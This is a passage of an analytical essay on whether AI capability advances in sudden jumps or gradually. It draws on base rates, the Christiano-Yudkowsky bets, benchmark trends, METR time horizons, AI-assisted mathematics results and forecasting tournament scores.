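Bensinger objected to giving an unexpected route to AGI only a 5% chance because the field was fairly efficient. He said he would not be confused by someone who gave his scenario a 25% chance and thought Yudkowsky was overconfident. If someone dismissed a jump because they already knew how developers would build AGI, he would not object to the form of their argument. By this standard, a sufficiently detailed and reliable model of AI would justify ignoring the base rate, whether it predicted a jump or ruled one out.

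It is reasonable to set the record of other technologies aside if at least one of these conditions holds:

- AI clearly belongs to a narrower class with enough cases to provide its own rate.
- Researchers know why other technologies improve smoothly, and the reason does not apply to AI.
- A model of how AI improves has predicted past progress well, in advance, and gives a clearly different answer.
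- AI capability has already jumped on the metric in question.

Evidence too weak to justify setting a heuristic aside should still change the estimate, without replacing it. Suppose a forecaster is 70% confident that the record applies to AI, and puts the chance of a jump at 5% if it does and 40% if it doesn't. The overall estimate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40%, or 15.5%.

Someone who thinks AI is an exception to a heuristic has to name what makes it different and explain why that makes jumps more likely. Ideally, they should also check whether past technologies with the same feature jumped more often than those without it. Saying only that AI is different is not enough, because every technology differs from all the others in some way. *The Specific Evidence Rule* argues that narrowing a reference class to one member removes the generality that makes it useful.

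The lack of a perfect reference class is not enough reason to set aside a base rate either. If no past technology is much like AGI, base rates are less reliable, but so are causal theories that nobody has tested on anything like AGI. A plausible story about a jump should not replace the base rate just because it is detailed. Karnofsky pointed out that startups have equally detailed stories.

### Preparing for something unlikely

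High stakes can justify preparing for a jump, but they do not make one more likely. Let p be the chance of a jump, L the loss if nobody has prepared, r the share of that loss that preparation would prevent, and c its cost. Preparation is worth paying for if

p × r × L > c.

Suppose a jump would cause a $1 trillion loss, and a $1 billion programme would prevent a tenth of it. The programme is worthwhile if the chance of a jump is above 1%. Shah's 5% and the 34% from the worked example are both above that, so people who disagree about the base rate can still agree to prepare.

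Raising the 5% to 34% because the loss would be terrible would count the loss twice, since the formula already includes it as L. A government that did so would pay up to $34 billion for a programme worth $5 billion. Some of that money might otherwise go towards preparing for gradual progress, which is 19 times as likely as a jump if the 5% estimate is right.

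## What the record of AI progress shows about jumps

AI's own record does not settle the question, so forecasters still depend partly on the history of other technologies. AI researchers have kept numerical records since the 1980s, and AI Impacts checked two of them for jumps as part of its survey. Those checks end in 2018, so they don't cover GPT-3 or later models.

### Chess, image recognition and Go

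AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. It used the year-end lists of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, on which the top rating rose by roughly 50 Elo points a year. A ten-year jump would have required a program rated about 550 points above the previous year's best, enough to score about 96% against it under the Elo formula. Such a jump was possible, so its absence is evidence for gradual progress, though from only one game.

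The result for image recognition is much weaker evidence. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs and get five guesses at each. The winning program failed on 28.2% of the images in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 15.3% in 2012. At the earlier pace of 2.4 points a year, AlexNet's gain of 10.5 points would have taken a little over four years, so it came more than three years early. However, even a program that made no errors would have been less than ten years early on this scale. AI Impacts also tried the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate, which have no such ceiling, and again found less than ten years. But all three calculations estimate the earlier trend from only two years of competition results.

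Go is a more disputed case. AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, five months later. DeepMind's paper *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) gives the single-machine version a rating of 2,890, compared with 1,929 for Crazy Stone, the strongest of the earlier programs it tested. That gap would equal nearly ten years of progress if Go programs had been gaining 100 points a year, but less than five if they had been gaining 200.

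Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that AlphaGo's leap looks smaller after accounting for DeepMind's hardware and effort. The hardware used during play can explain only part of the leap, since running AlphaGo on more than twenty times as many chips added just 250 points. Effort is a better explanation, because hobbyists and small teams had written most of the earlier programs. That made Go the kind of neglected problem in which Christiano expects a large laboratory to make giant improvements.

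Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the next version, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games and, after three days of playing against itself, surpassed the program that had beaten Lee. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he took this as evidence that a simple design can pass quickly through the whole range of human ability. Hanson replied that success at one narrow game is little evidence of how many separate tools general intelligence needs. AI can cross the human range within months in a single field, as AlphaGo did, but we can't infer from a board game whether it would do so in all fields at once.

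### Abilities that appear suddenly with scale

The question came up again with language models, because some of their abilities seemed to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues (2022), called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no arithmetic problems right, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

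Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these leaps came from the way researchers scored the answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics. One gives no credit unless the whole answer is exactly right. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the same models improved gradually.

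A simple calculation reproduces the effect. Suppose a task has ten steps, a mistake on any step ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. The chance of success is then the accuracy on one step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On a task that requires ten correct steps in a row, raising accuracy per step from 80% to 95% lifts the success rate from about 11% to 60%. A plot of finished tasks would make an ability seem to appear, even though accuracy per step improved only modestly.

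This explains the leap but doesn't make it an illusion. A customer who needs a working program gets no value from one with nine correct parts out of ten, so the stricter metric may be the one that matters. The finding still helps the gradualist, because a forecaster who measures performance on each step and knows how many steps there are can predict when the whole task will become possible.

Emergence also describes how abilities change with model size rather than over time. The versions of GPT-3 that Wei and colleagues compared did not come out one after another over several years. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, an ability that appears over a tenfold increase in scale takes about 20 months to appear, which is abrupt compared with most technologies but far from instantaneous.

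Scoring does not explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predict text. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain value, and then they improved. This happened even on a smooth metric.

Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed a third explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained the same small models many times from different random starting points and found that, on some tasks, each run either learned the skill or largely failed to. The proportion of runs that succeeded changed smoothly with model size. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 10%, and the chance of success rises from 20% to 60% as models grow. The average score then rises from 26% to 58%, but each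 run still scores either 10% or 90%. A company that can afford only one training run at the largest size would see just one of those two scores. The chance of learning a skill could therefore rise smoothly while the skill itself appears suddenly, and the previous model might give no warning.

### Whether a few ideas did most of the work

Shulman's averaging argument assumes that no single idea is worth as much as all the others put together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), tests a similar assumption. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from small models to see how much each contributed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others described in the literature accounted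 for less than a further tenfold gain.

Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The transformer improves faster with extra computing power than the design it replaced, so its advantage grows from modest in small models to huge in large ones. Allowing for this, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of which they attribute to the transformer.

This is evidence against the claim that ideas are seldom so unequal, but it doesn't imply that progress jumped. Suppose a new design starts out twice as efficient as the old one, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. After a millionfold increase, it is 128 times as efficient. The whole gain comes from one idea, but it arrives over many years, as developers build larger models.

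The same arithmetic is less reassuring about ideas that nobody has found yet. If researchers had overlooked this design until computing power had grown a millionfold, the 128-fold gain would have been available at once. This is the kind of jump that Ngo worries neglected ideas could cause, and it would be far larger than the fourfold gain that Christiano said would surprise him.

### METR's time horizon

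The time horizon is the nearest thing to a long-running record for today's AI systems. METR (2026) estimated in January that it had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, and every 131 days for models released since 2023. A year of growth at the recent pace equals about 18 months at the long-run pace. This is a change in rate, and its size depends on METR's choice of tasks, since the previous set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the same recent period.

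The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 110 days. It put growth before 2024 at about threefold a year. It attributed the change to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Developers had been increasing spending on this method much faster than their total spending, which they cannot do forever, so the post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

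METR's November update does not yet show a slowdown on tasks that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, and gives a four-month doubling time for the original plot.

Individual models can still score well above the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. At the long-run pace, that gain should have taken about eight months, so Opus 4.6 arrived five to six months early. But the 95% confidence interval for its horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the bottom of that range, Opus 4.6 was about two months late, and at the top, it was nearly two years early. Even two years is far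 short of a ten-year jump, but where in that range the model falls matters a great deal when forecasting the next year.

METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than its individual points. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a plausible systematic error could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. This error would shift the whole line without changing its slope, because it would affect every model equally. The reanalysis could not test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that would change the slope.

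A steady trend on these tasks may also be a poor guide to other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on AI's performance in real work at two companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

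METR's own update found something similar. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports. This is limited evidence against a sudden jump, because a score of zero on an all-or-nothing measure can't distinguish models that are hopeless at designing tests from models that are one or two improvements away from designing useful ones. On the ten-step task, a model with 50% accuracy per step would score about zero, and one with 70% accuracy would quite often score zero in a small sample.

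### Claude Mythos Preview and software flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because it considered the model's hacking ability dangerous. Many people saw this as a jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested that view by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, which mostly measures the ability to exploit known flaws in software. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

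Seven months is less than a moderate jump by AI Impacts' standard, but it is still a departure from the trend's level, and a fairly big one for a trend line that began only in early 2025. An organization that had planned its defences by extrapolating that line would have had seven months less to prepare than it expected.

The evidence is less clear for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Among 21 large organizations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so they may have searched harder. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had already scanned their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already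 very good at finding flaws, which makes them the kind of weaker precursor that Christiano expects.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports continued improvement on single hacking challenges and a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The ten-step task would produce the same pattern. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of the simulated attacks in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it at all. If an attack had ten equally hard steps, a 30% success rate would require about 89% accuracy per step. A model with 70% accuracy per step would complete 2.8% of attacks, and would fail all ten attempts about three-quarters of the time. The difference between zero and three successes would matter greatly to a network's owner, but a moderate improvement in the underlying skill could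 explain it.

Whether Mythos broke the trend also depends on what the trend includes. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that it didn't, after allowing for the model's larger size and the time since earlier models. He adds that the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a trend break in itself. Explaining the source of a jump doesn't change the abilities that people have to deal with.

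### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The strongest recent evidence of a change in pace concerns one company, Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

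Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the new pace of improvement at 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The published estimate comes from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Other analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can judge only part of the case.

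If the central figure is right, Anthropic made 1.9 years of progress in one year and ended the year about 11 months ahead of its old trend, a lead it built up over several models. This is the kind of acceleration that gradualists such as Christiano have long predicted, rather than a sudden jump in the level of capability.

A one-time jump and a faster trend are hard to tell apart in so short a record. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that the scores of public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with progress otherwise keeping its old pace. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep also fits well. Grace often found a jump followed by a faster trend in past technologies, so a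 forecaster need not choose between the two.

The cause of the acceleration matters more than the shape of the curve, because a feedback loop could keep speeding up progress where a single improvement in training would not. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but thinks other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024: Anthropic may just have got the same benefit as OpenAI from the same kind of training, but later. On a similar index, OpenAI's pace roughly doubled once, in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's roughly doubled once, about a year later.

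If Anthropic was catching up, its pace should now hold steady, as OpenAI's did after 2024, but if AI is driving the acceleration, the pace should keep rising. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that AI is the cause and works out how much it must be helping. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better software. If computing power normally supplies half of the progress and has not sped up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. If it supplies a third, software has to improve two and a half times as fast. Improving software requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights these equally,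 the speed-up in work must be the square of the speed-up in software. Cotra estimates that work must have sped up four to nine times, and raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find.

Employees' informal estimates average about twelve times, a similar figure. If Cotra's figure is roughly right, a tenfold increase in one input only doubled output. That supports the sceptics' point about bottlenecks and diminishing returns, which here offset most of the gain. It doesn't show that they will offset the next gain, and Cotra herself thinks the process could compound extremely fast.

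### Claude and the zeros of the zeta function

None of these cases is a large jump in AI's own performance. Progress in a field can jump, however, when AI enters it after people have been advancing slowly by themselves.

The Riemann zeta function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the function's nontrivial zeros, the points that matter where it equals zero, lie on a single vertical line called the critical line. For decades, mathematicians also tried to prove the weaker claim that at least a certain share of these zeros lie there. Even a share of 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros would not change the percentage.

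Brian Conrey raised the proven share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros on the critical line to 40.88% in *More than two fifths of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function are on the critical line* (1989). Hung Bui, Conrey and Matthew Young reached 41.05% in 2011, and Shaoji Feng reached 41.28% in 2012. Kyle Pratt and colleagues passed five-twelfths, or 41.67%, in 2020. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%, as described in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026).

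Anthropic does not express this as a number of years, but AI Impacts' formula can be applied to the published bounds:

past rate = (41.67 − 40.88) ÷ 31 ≈ 0.0255 percentage points a year

size of jump = (67.2 − 41.67) ÷ 0.0255 − 6 ≈ 1,000 years

The size of the jump depends heavily on the choice of trend. It is about 135 years if the trend starts in 1974, when Norman Levinson proved that more than a third of the zeros lie on the line, and about 770 years if the trend is exponential and starts in 1989. All three estimates exceed a century, and the new value is far outside any plausible continuation of the old ones, so this would count as a large robust discontinuity. Specialists had been trying to improve this metric, so the jump is harder for gradualists to dismiss than one on an obscure measure.

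A smooth rise in AI's mathematical ability could explain the timing. A new technology can improve for years without affecting a record until it is good enough to compete, as aeroplanes did before they could cross the Atlantic. Models that could solve only school problems, and later only university problems, did not improve the zeta bound.

AI's ability explains much less about the size of the jump. The human trend was so slow that raising the bound by a single percentage point would have put Claude about 33 years ahead. The rest of the gain came from the mathematics. Papers since Levinson's had mostly made small improvements to his approach. Claude instead combined a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000 with recent work by four mathematicians, who had shown how to use a set of techniques from 1973 without assuming the Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told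 Scientific American (*No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*) that the problem had needed "a new real idea". A person who had thought of the same combination would have caused the same jump.

This resembles the superconductors of 1987 more than the Atlantic flight. Experts had been improving one approach while a better one was available, and the discovery brought a much larger improvement than the trend suggested. AI may make such discoveries more common because it can try so many approaches with little effort. Claude first tried 650 ideas that failed. On a second attempt, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, of which two developed the key ideas and 13 checked the arguments. The staff member who prompted it was not a mathematician and mostly sent encouragement.

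People heard about the zeta bound because the attempt succeeded, so it doesn't show how many other records AI has failed to improve. It is good evidence that AI can cause large jumps in human fields, but we can't infer much from it about how often that happens.

It also doesn't show that Claude's ability jumped. An experimenter could test this by giving earlier versions of the model the same prompt and computing budget many times. If the success rate rose gradually from one version to the next, say from 1 run in 1,000 to 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, AI would have improved smoothly even though mathematics advanced suddenly. If every earlier version failed every time, smooth improvement would be a less likely explanation, although it could still produce that result if the task requires many correct steps in a row.

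## Predictions made in advance and how they came out

People judging a past case usually know how it ended when they choose the metric and trend line. Someone who states a probability beforehand can't change either afterwards. In the 2021 discussion with colleagues, Christiano predicted how he and Yudkowsky would argue over AlphaGo Zero. He would say the program was not really above the deep learning trend, once somebody traced that trend backwards. Yudkowsky would reply that nobody had been measuring the trend at the time. Both would have a point, and the case would not resolve their disagreement.

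Predictions made in advance are also harder to defend by adding exceptions later. A forecaster who gives an event an 8% chance, based on the rule that a weaker version comes first, will lose credit if the event happens.

### Why the two sides could hardly find a bet

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything Yudkowsky chose, partly because he was frustrated at being told that reality keeps surprising people like him. Yudkowsky doubted that they would disagree about any ordinary quantity, since each thought ordinary trends fitted his own view. For example, he imagined predicting that AI would keep taking less and less time to go from human to superhuman performance at a task. In this imagined exchange, Christiano would happily bet on the same trend and Yudkowsky would protest that the trend was his, so they would have nothing to bet on.

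Cotra suggested picking a set of performance measures and betting on how many would rise above the trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky liked the principle but expected trends on benchmarks to continue, if only because developers aim at them. He thought people's own sense of a system's intelligence would be harder to fool, but also much harder to bet on.

Yudkowsky then listed events that would make him think he was living in the world Christiano described, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year or a developer spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano didn't expect programmers to earn that much, and expected the $10 trillion model only after people had faced the main danger from AI. Christiano was willing to bet on fast economic growth before the end of the world. But he admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world ended,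 in which case Yudkowsky couldn't collect.

They disagreed widely about the arrival of AGI but made similar predictions about the next few years, so any test in those years was likely to be weak evidence, whoever won.

### A proof before the boom

Yudkowsky proposed the Riemann hypothesis as something AI might prove before it had much effect on the economy. Christiano gave a one in three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained growth of 7% a year in world output. Yudkowsky thought the proof coming first sounded more like the world he expected than the one Christiano expected.

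On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with an unreleased version of Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers confirmed within a day that the code proves the right statement and that several independent checking programs accept it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports repeating the check on university servers and finding no errors.

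The proof clearly came before the growth. World output doubles about every 25 years, so it grows about 2.8% a year, far less than 7%. Christiano also meant a few years of growth at that rate, rather than just one.

Someone could still dispute the word "automated", because Häggström (2026) says in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that Alpöge got the proof by "judicious and patient prompting". However, TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Alpöge was still working to absorb its mathematics, so he can hardly have supplied most of the argument himself.

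How much credit Yudkowsky deserves depends on how likely he thought this order of events was, which he was reluctant to say. Christiano guessed that Yudkowsky would put the chance above 90%, but Yudkowsky declined to do so. He was confident only that the growth would not come first, and thought the world might well end before either happened. He put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at perhaps 65% if AGI was a long way off. If AGI was about five years away, he lowered that to 40%, because in a rush nobody might get round to it. He also worried that growth could reach 7% for reasons unrelated to AI.

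Christiano's figure is uncertain too. The next day he said that a proof was "not that surprising", since 7% growth would come fairly late, leaving plenty of time for a proof first. He gave no new number, but the table includes 50% as an illustration. The table shows how confident in Yudkowsky's view a reader should now be if they began evenly split.

| Chance of this order on Yudkowsky's view | If Christiano's view gave it 33% | If Christiano's view gave it 50% |
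|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | 44% |
| 65% | 66% | 57% |
| 90% | 73% | 64% |

Based on the numbers the two men gave, a reader who starts at 50% should move to somewhere between 55% and 66%. If Christiano's second thoughts are closer to his real view, the proof is hardly evidence. Even the larger update is about whether striking abilities arrive before economic growth, a question only loosely connected to whether AI capability jumps.

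In 2021, Yudkowsky suspected that the Riemann hypothesis might be "unfairly targetable" by the methods of the day while they were still far from AGI. He now treats the proof as much more important than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that for three decades beforehand, people had named this problem as the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods used in the proof to generalize to anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI.

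People had named the problem in advance, which answers the worry that AI was only solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Yudkowsky's earlier worry remains. Mathematics as a whole may suit AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof but not most business decisions.

### The Olympiad bet

The clearest bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which about 8% of contestants win gold medals. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from early 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold under its time limits in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as 16%.

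Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He defined the hardest problem in advance as problem 6, but problem 3 would count instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal result in July 2025 (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI reported the same score, 35 points out of 42. Both systems solved the first five problems and missed the sixth, which only 6 of the 630 human contestants solved completely, according to the blogger Simon Willison. The sixth problem was a combinatorics puzzle about tiling a large grid (TBPN Digest, 2025, *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad*), so it counted as the hardest problem under Christiano's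 rule.

Yudkowsky therefore won the bet on gold, and a commenter on the original post says Christiano confirmed it. But the AI systems failed on the problem Christiano had been more confident about. The 2024 result doesn't change this, because Google's systems took two to three days to solve four problems, far longer than the contest allows.

Yudkowsky gave the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result favours Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, which Christiano called "1 bit of epistemic credit". If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Yudkowsky never gave a figure for the hardest problem, so nobody can compare their forecasts for it.

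Christiano had also written in advance that if an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. These changes would multiply the odds by about 2.3 and 2. He said the change would be smaller if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

One reader thought that even doubling one's trust in Yudkowsky would be far too much, because the bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking, not their whole theories. Christiano largely agreed. He had already said that the bet would reveal little about whether crowded fields progress smoothly, since few people had worked on automated theorem proving. The bet also didn't test extrapolation, because in 2022 there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

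Another commenter, who had helped to judge a harder contest, warned that gold might be much easier for a machine than it looked. He thought a program built from specialized solvers might score 35 points on a favourable set of problems, like the 2015 set, without coming close to solving a combinatorics problem 6. The programs that won gold in 2025 scored 35 and failed to solve problem 6, which was in combinatorics, although Google's entry was a version of its Gemini model and not a collection of specialized solvers.

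AI solved the hardest problems a year after the bet expired. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that an investor gave the 2026 problems to four leading models, all of which scored 42. The best AI scores for 2024, 2025 and 2026 were 28, 35 and 42 points, a gain of one problem each year. These scores don't look like a sudden jump, though they understate the progress because the 2024 systems took days.

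### Can one clever idea still beat four times the computing?

Christiano predicted that a single innovation would rarely help as much as quadrupling the computing power. He defined an innovation as something that took little work compared with all previous work on the problem. His prediction is a much better test of gradualism than either mathematical question. Yudkowsky expected more gains as big as the transformer's. He also thought AGI would need at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four.

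Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed a hypothetical case in which DeepMind releases a translation program in 2023 that matches the previous best with a twelfth of the training compute. Christiano said he would want to know how good Google's own translation was by then, and whether the gain applied to a task that people were already trying to improve. The gain would surprise him most if it appeared in a clean comparison on an established benchmark. Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that anyone would release the data needed to make such a comparison for expensive models.

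He seems to have been right about the difficulty. The best candidate for such an innovation is the training that taught language models to reason at length. Figures in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* show how unevenly it helped. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 at the end of 2024, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 24%. The best score rose from 55% to 71.7% on a test of fixing real software, but barely changed on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research.

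o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath by 22 points, more than all the later gains in 2025, which brought it to 40.7%. That is certainly a jump, but it counts against Christiano's prediction only if the older method would have done worse than o3 with four times the computing, and the scores alone can't show that. It's also unclear how much work went into the idea behind o3.

The study by Gundlach and colleagues comes closer to measuring how much individual ideas contribute. It attributes most of the gain from better algorithms to the transformer, which is consistent with Christiano's view that later ideas have been smaller. But the study covers progress only up to 2023, so this prediction is still unresolved. Reasoning models are the main reason to think Christiano may have been wrong.

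Counting big insights afterwards would not help much, because in 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano couldn't agree on whether the field had already had one. Yudkowsky's example was the discovery of how to train deep networks without the signals inside them growing out of control or fading away. Christiano thought this was an accumulation of small improvements by different people.

Christiano's broader prediction, that machine learning would become less jumpy as it grew, has done better on the measures people track. The models that seemed most startling in 2026 were only months ahead of their trends. He also predicted that the argument would continue. He said that tracked metrics would not jump, but that Yudkowsky would point to new applications nobody had considered, and Christiano would answer that they weren't very valuable.

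The mathematical results of autumn 2026 fit this description well. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372 of them on a single day in October, most of them full solutions. Each result used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which the paper very roughly estimates to cost $100 to $1,000. There was no long record of how many open problems an AI could solve for that money, so the release broke no established trend. Christiano can fairly claim to have foreseen this, but it also shows that his prediction allows for large advances that people watching only the established benchmarks would have had little warning of.

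### How the forecasters did

One bet between two people is weak evidence about heuristics in general, but tournaments collect hundreds of forecasts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about the risks facing humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of 172 questions.

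Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability they gave to the results that occurred. The first three rows are benchmarks for language models.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

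The experts' figure for the Olympiad was almost the same as Christiano's. Yudkowsky had considered betting against Christiano by adopting the superforecasters' predictions. If he had, the gold medal would have favoured Christiano by about 3.5 to 1.

The forecasters overestimated progress in carbon capture and green hydrogen, so they were not simply sceptical about technology. They expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. They also expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was. A general belief that new technology disappoints would have made these forecasts more accurate but their AI forecasts less accurate.

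Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat extending the trend. This supports extending trends, though less than it seems, because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with forecasters' views about long-term risks, so we can't use the scores to decide whose forecasts of AGI to trust.

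A survey at the start of 2025 produced more accurate forecasts. Its 421 respondents were mostly junior AI professionals who expected powerful AI soon. Epoch AI reports that their median forecasts for the end of the year were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, they predicted 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. They overestimated the score for software fixing by about 7 points, and underestimated the scores for computer use by about 13 points and for a test of hacking by 20. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later.

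The same forecasters were much further off on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenues of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. This is some evidence for Christiano's view that AI will become economically important well before AGI.

### Two Millennium problems in three months

The institute has since set up a standing panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. It asked them how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis and each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The median estimate for 2030 was about 20% in both groups.

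In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he said 40%. He started with the historical rate. The seven problems were about a century old on average and people had solved one, which is roughly one solution per 700 problem-years. The six remaining problems would add about 30 problem-years between 2025 and 2030, so at that rate the chance of a solution by then would be about 4%.

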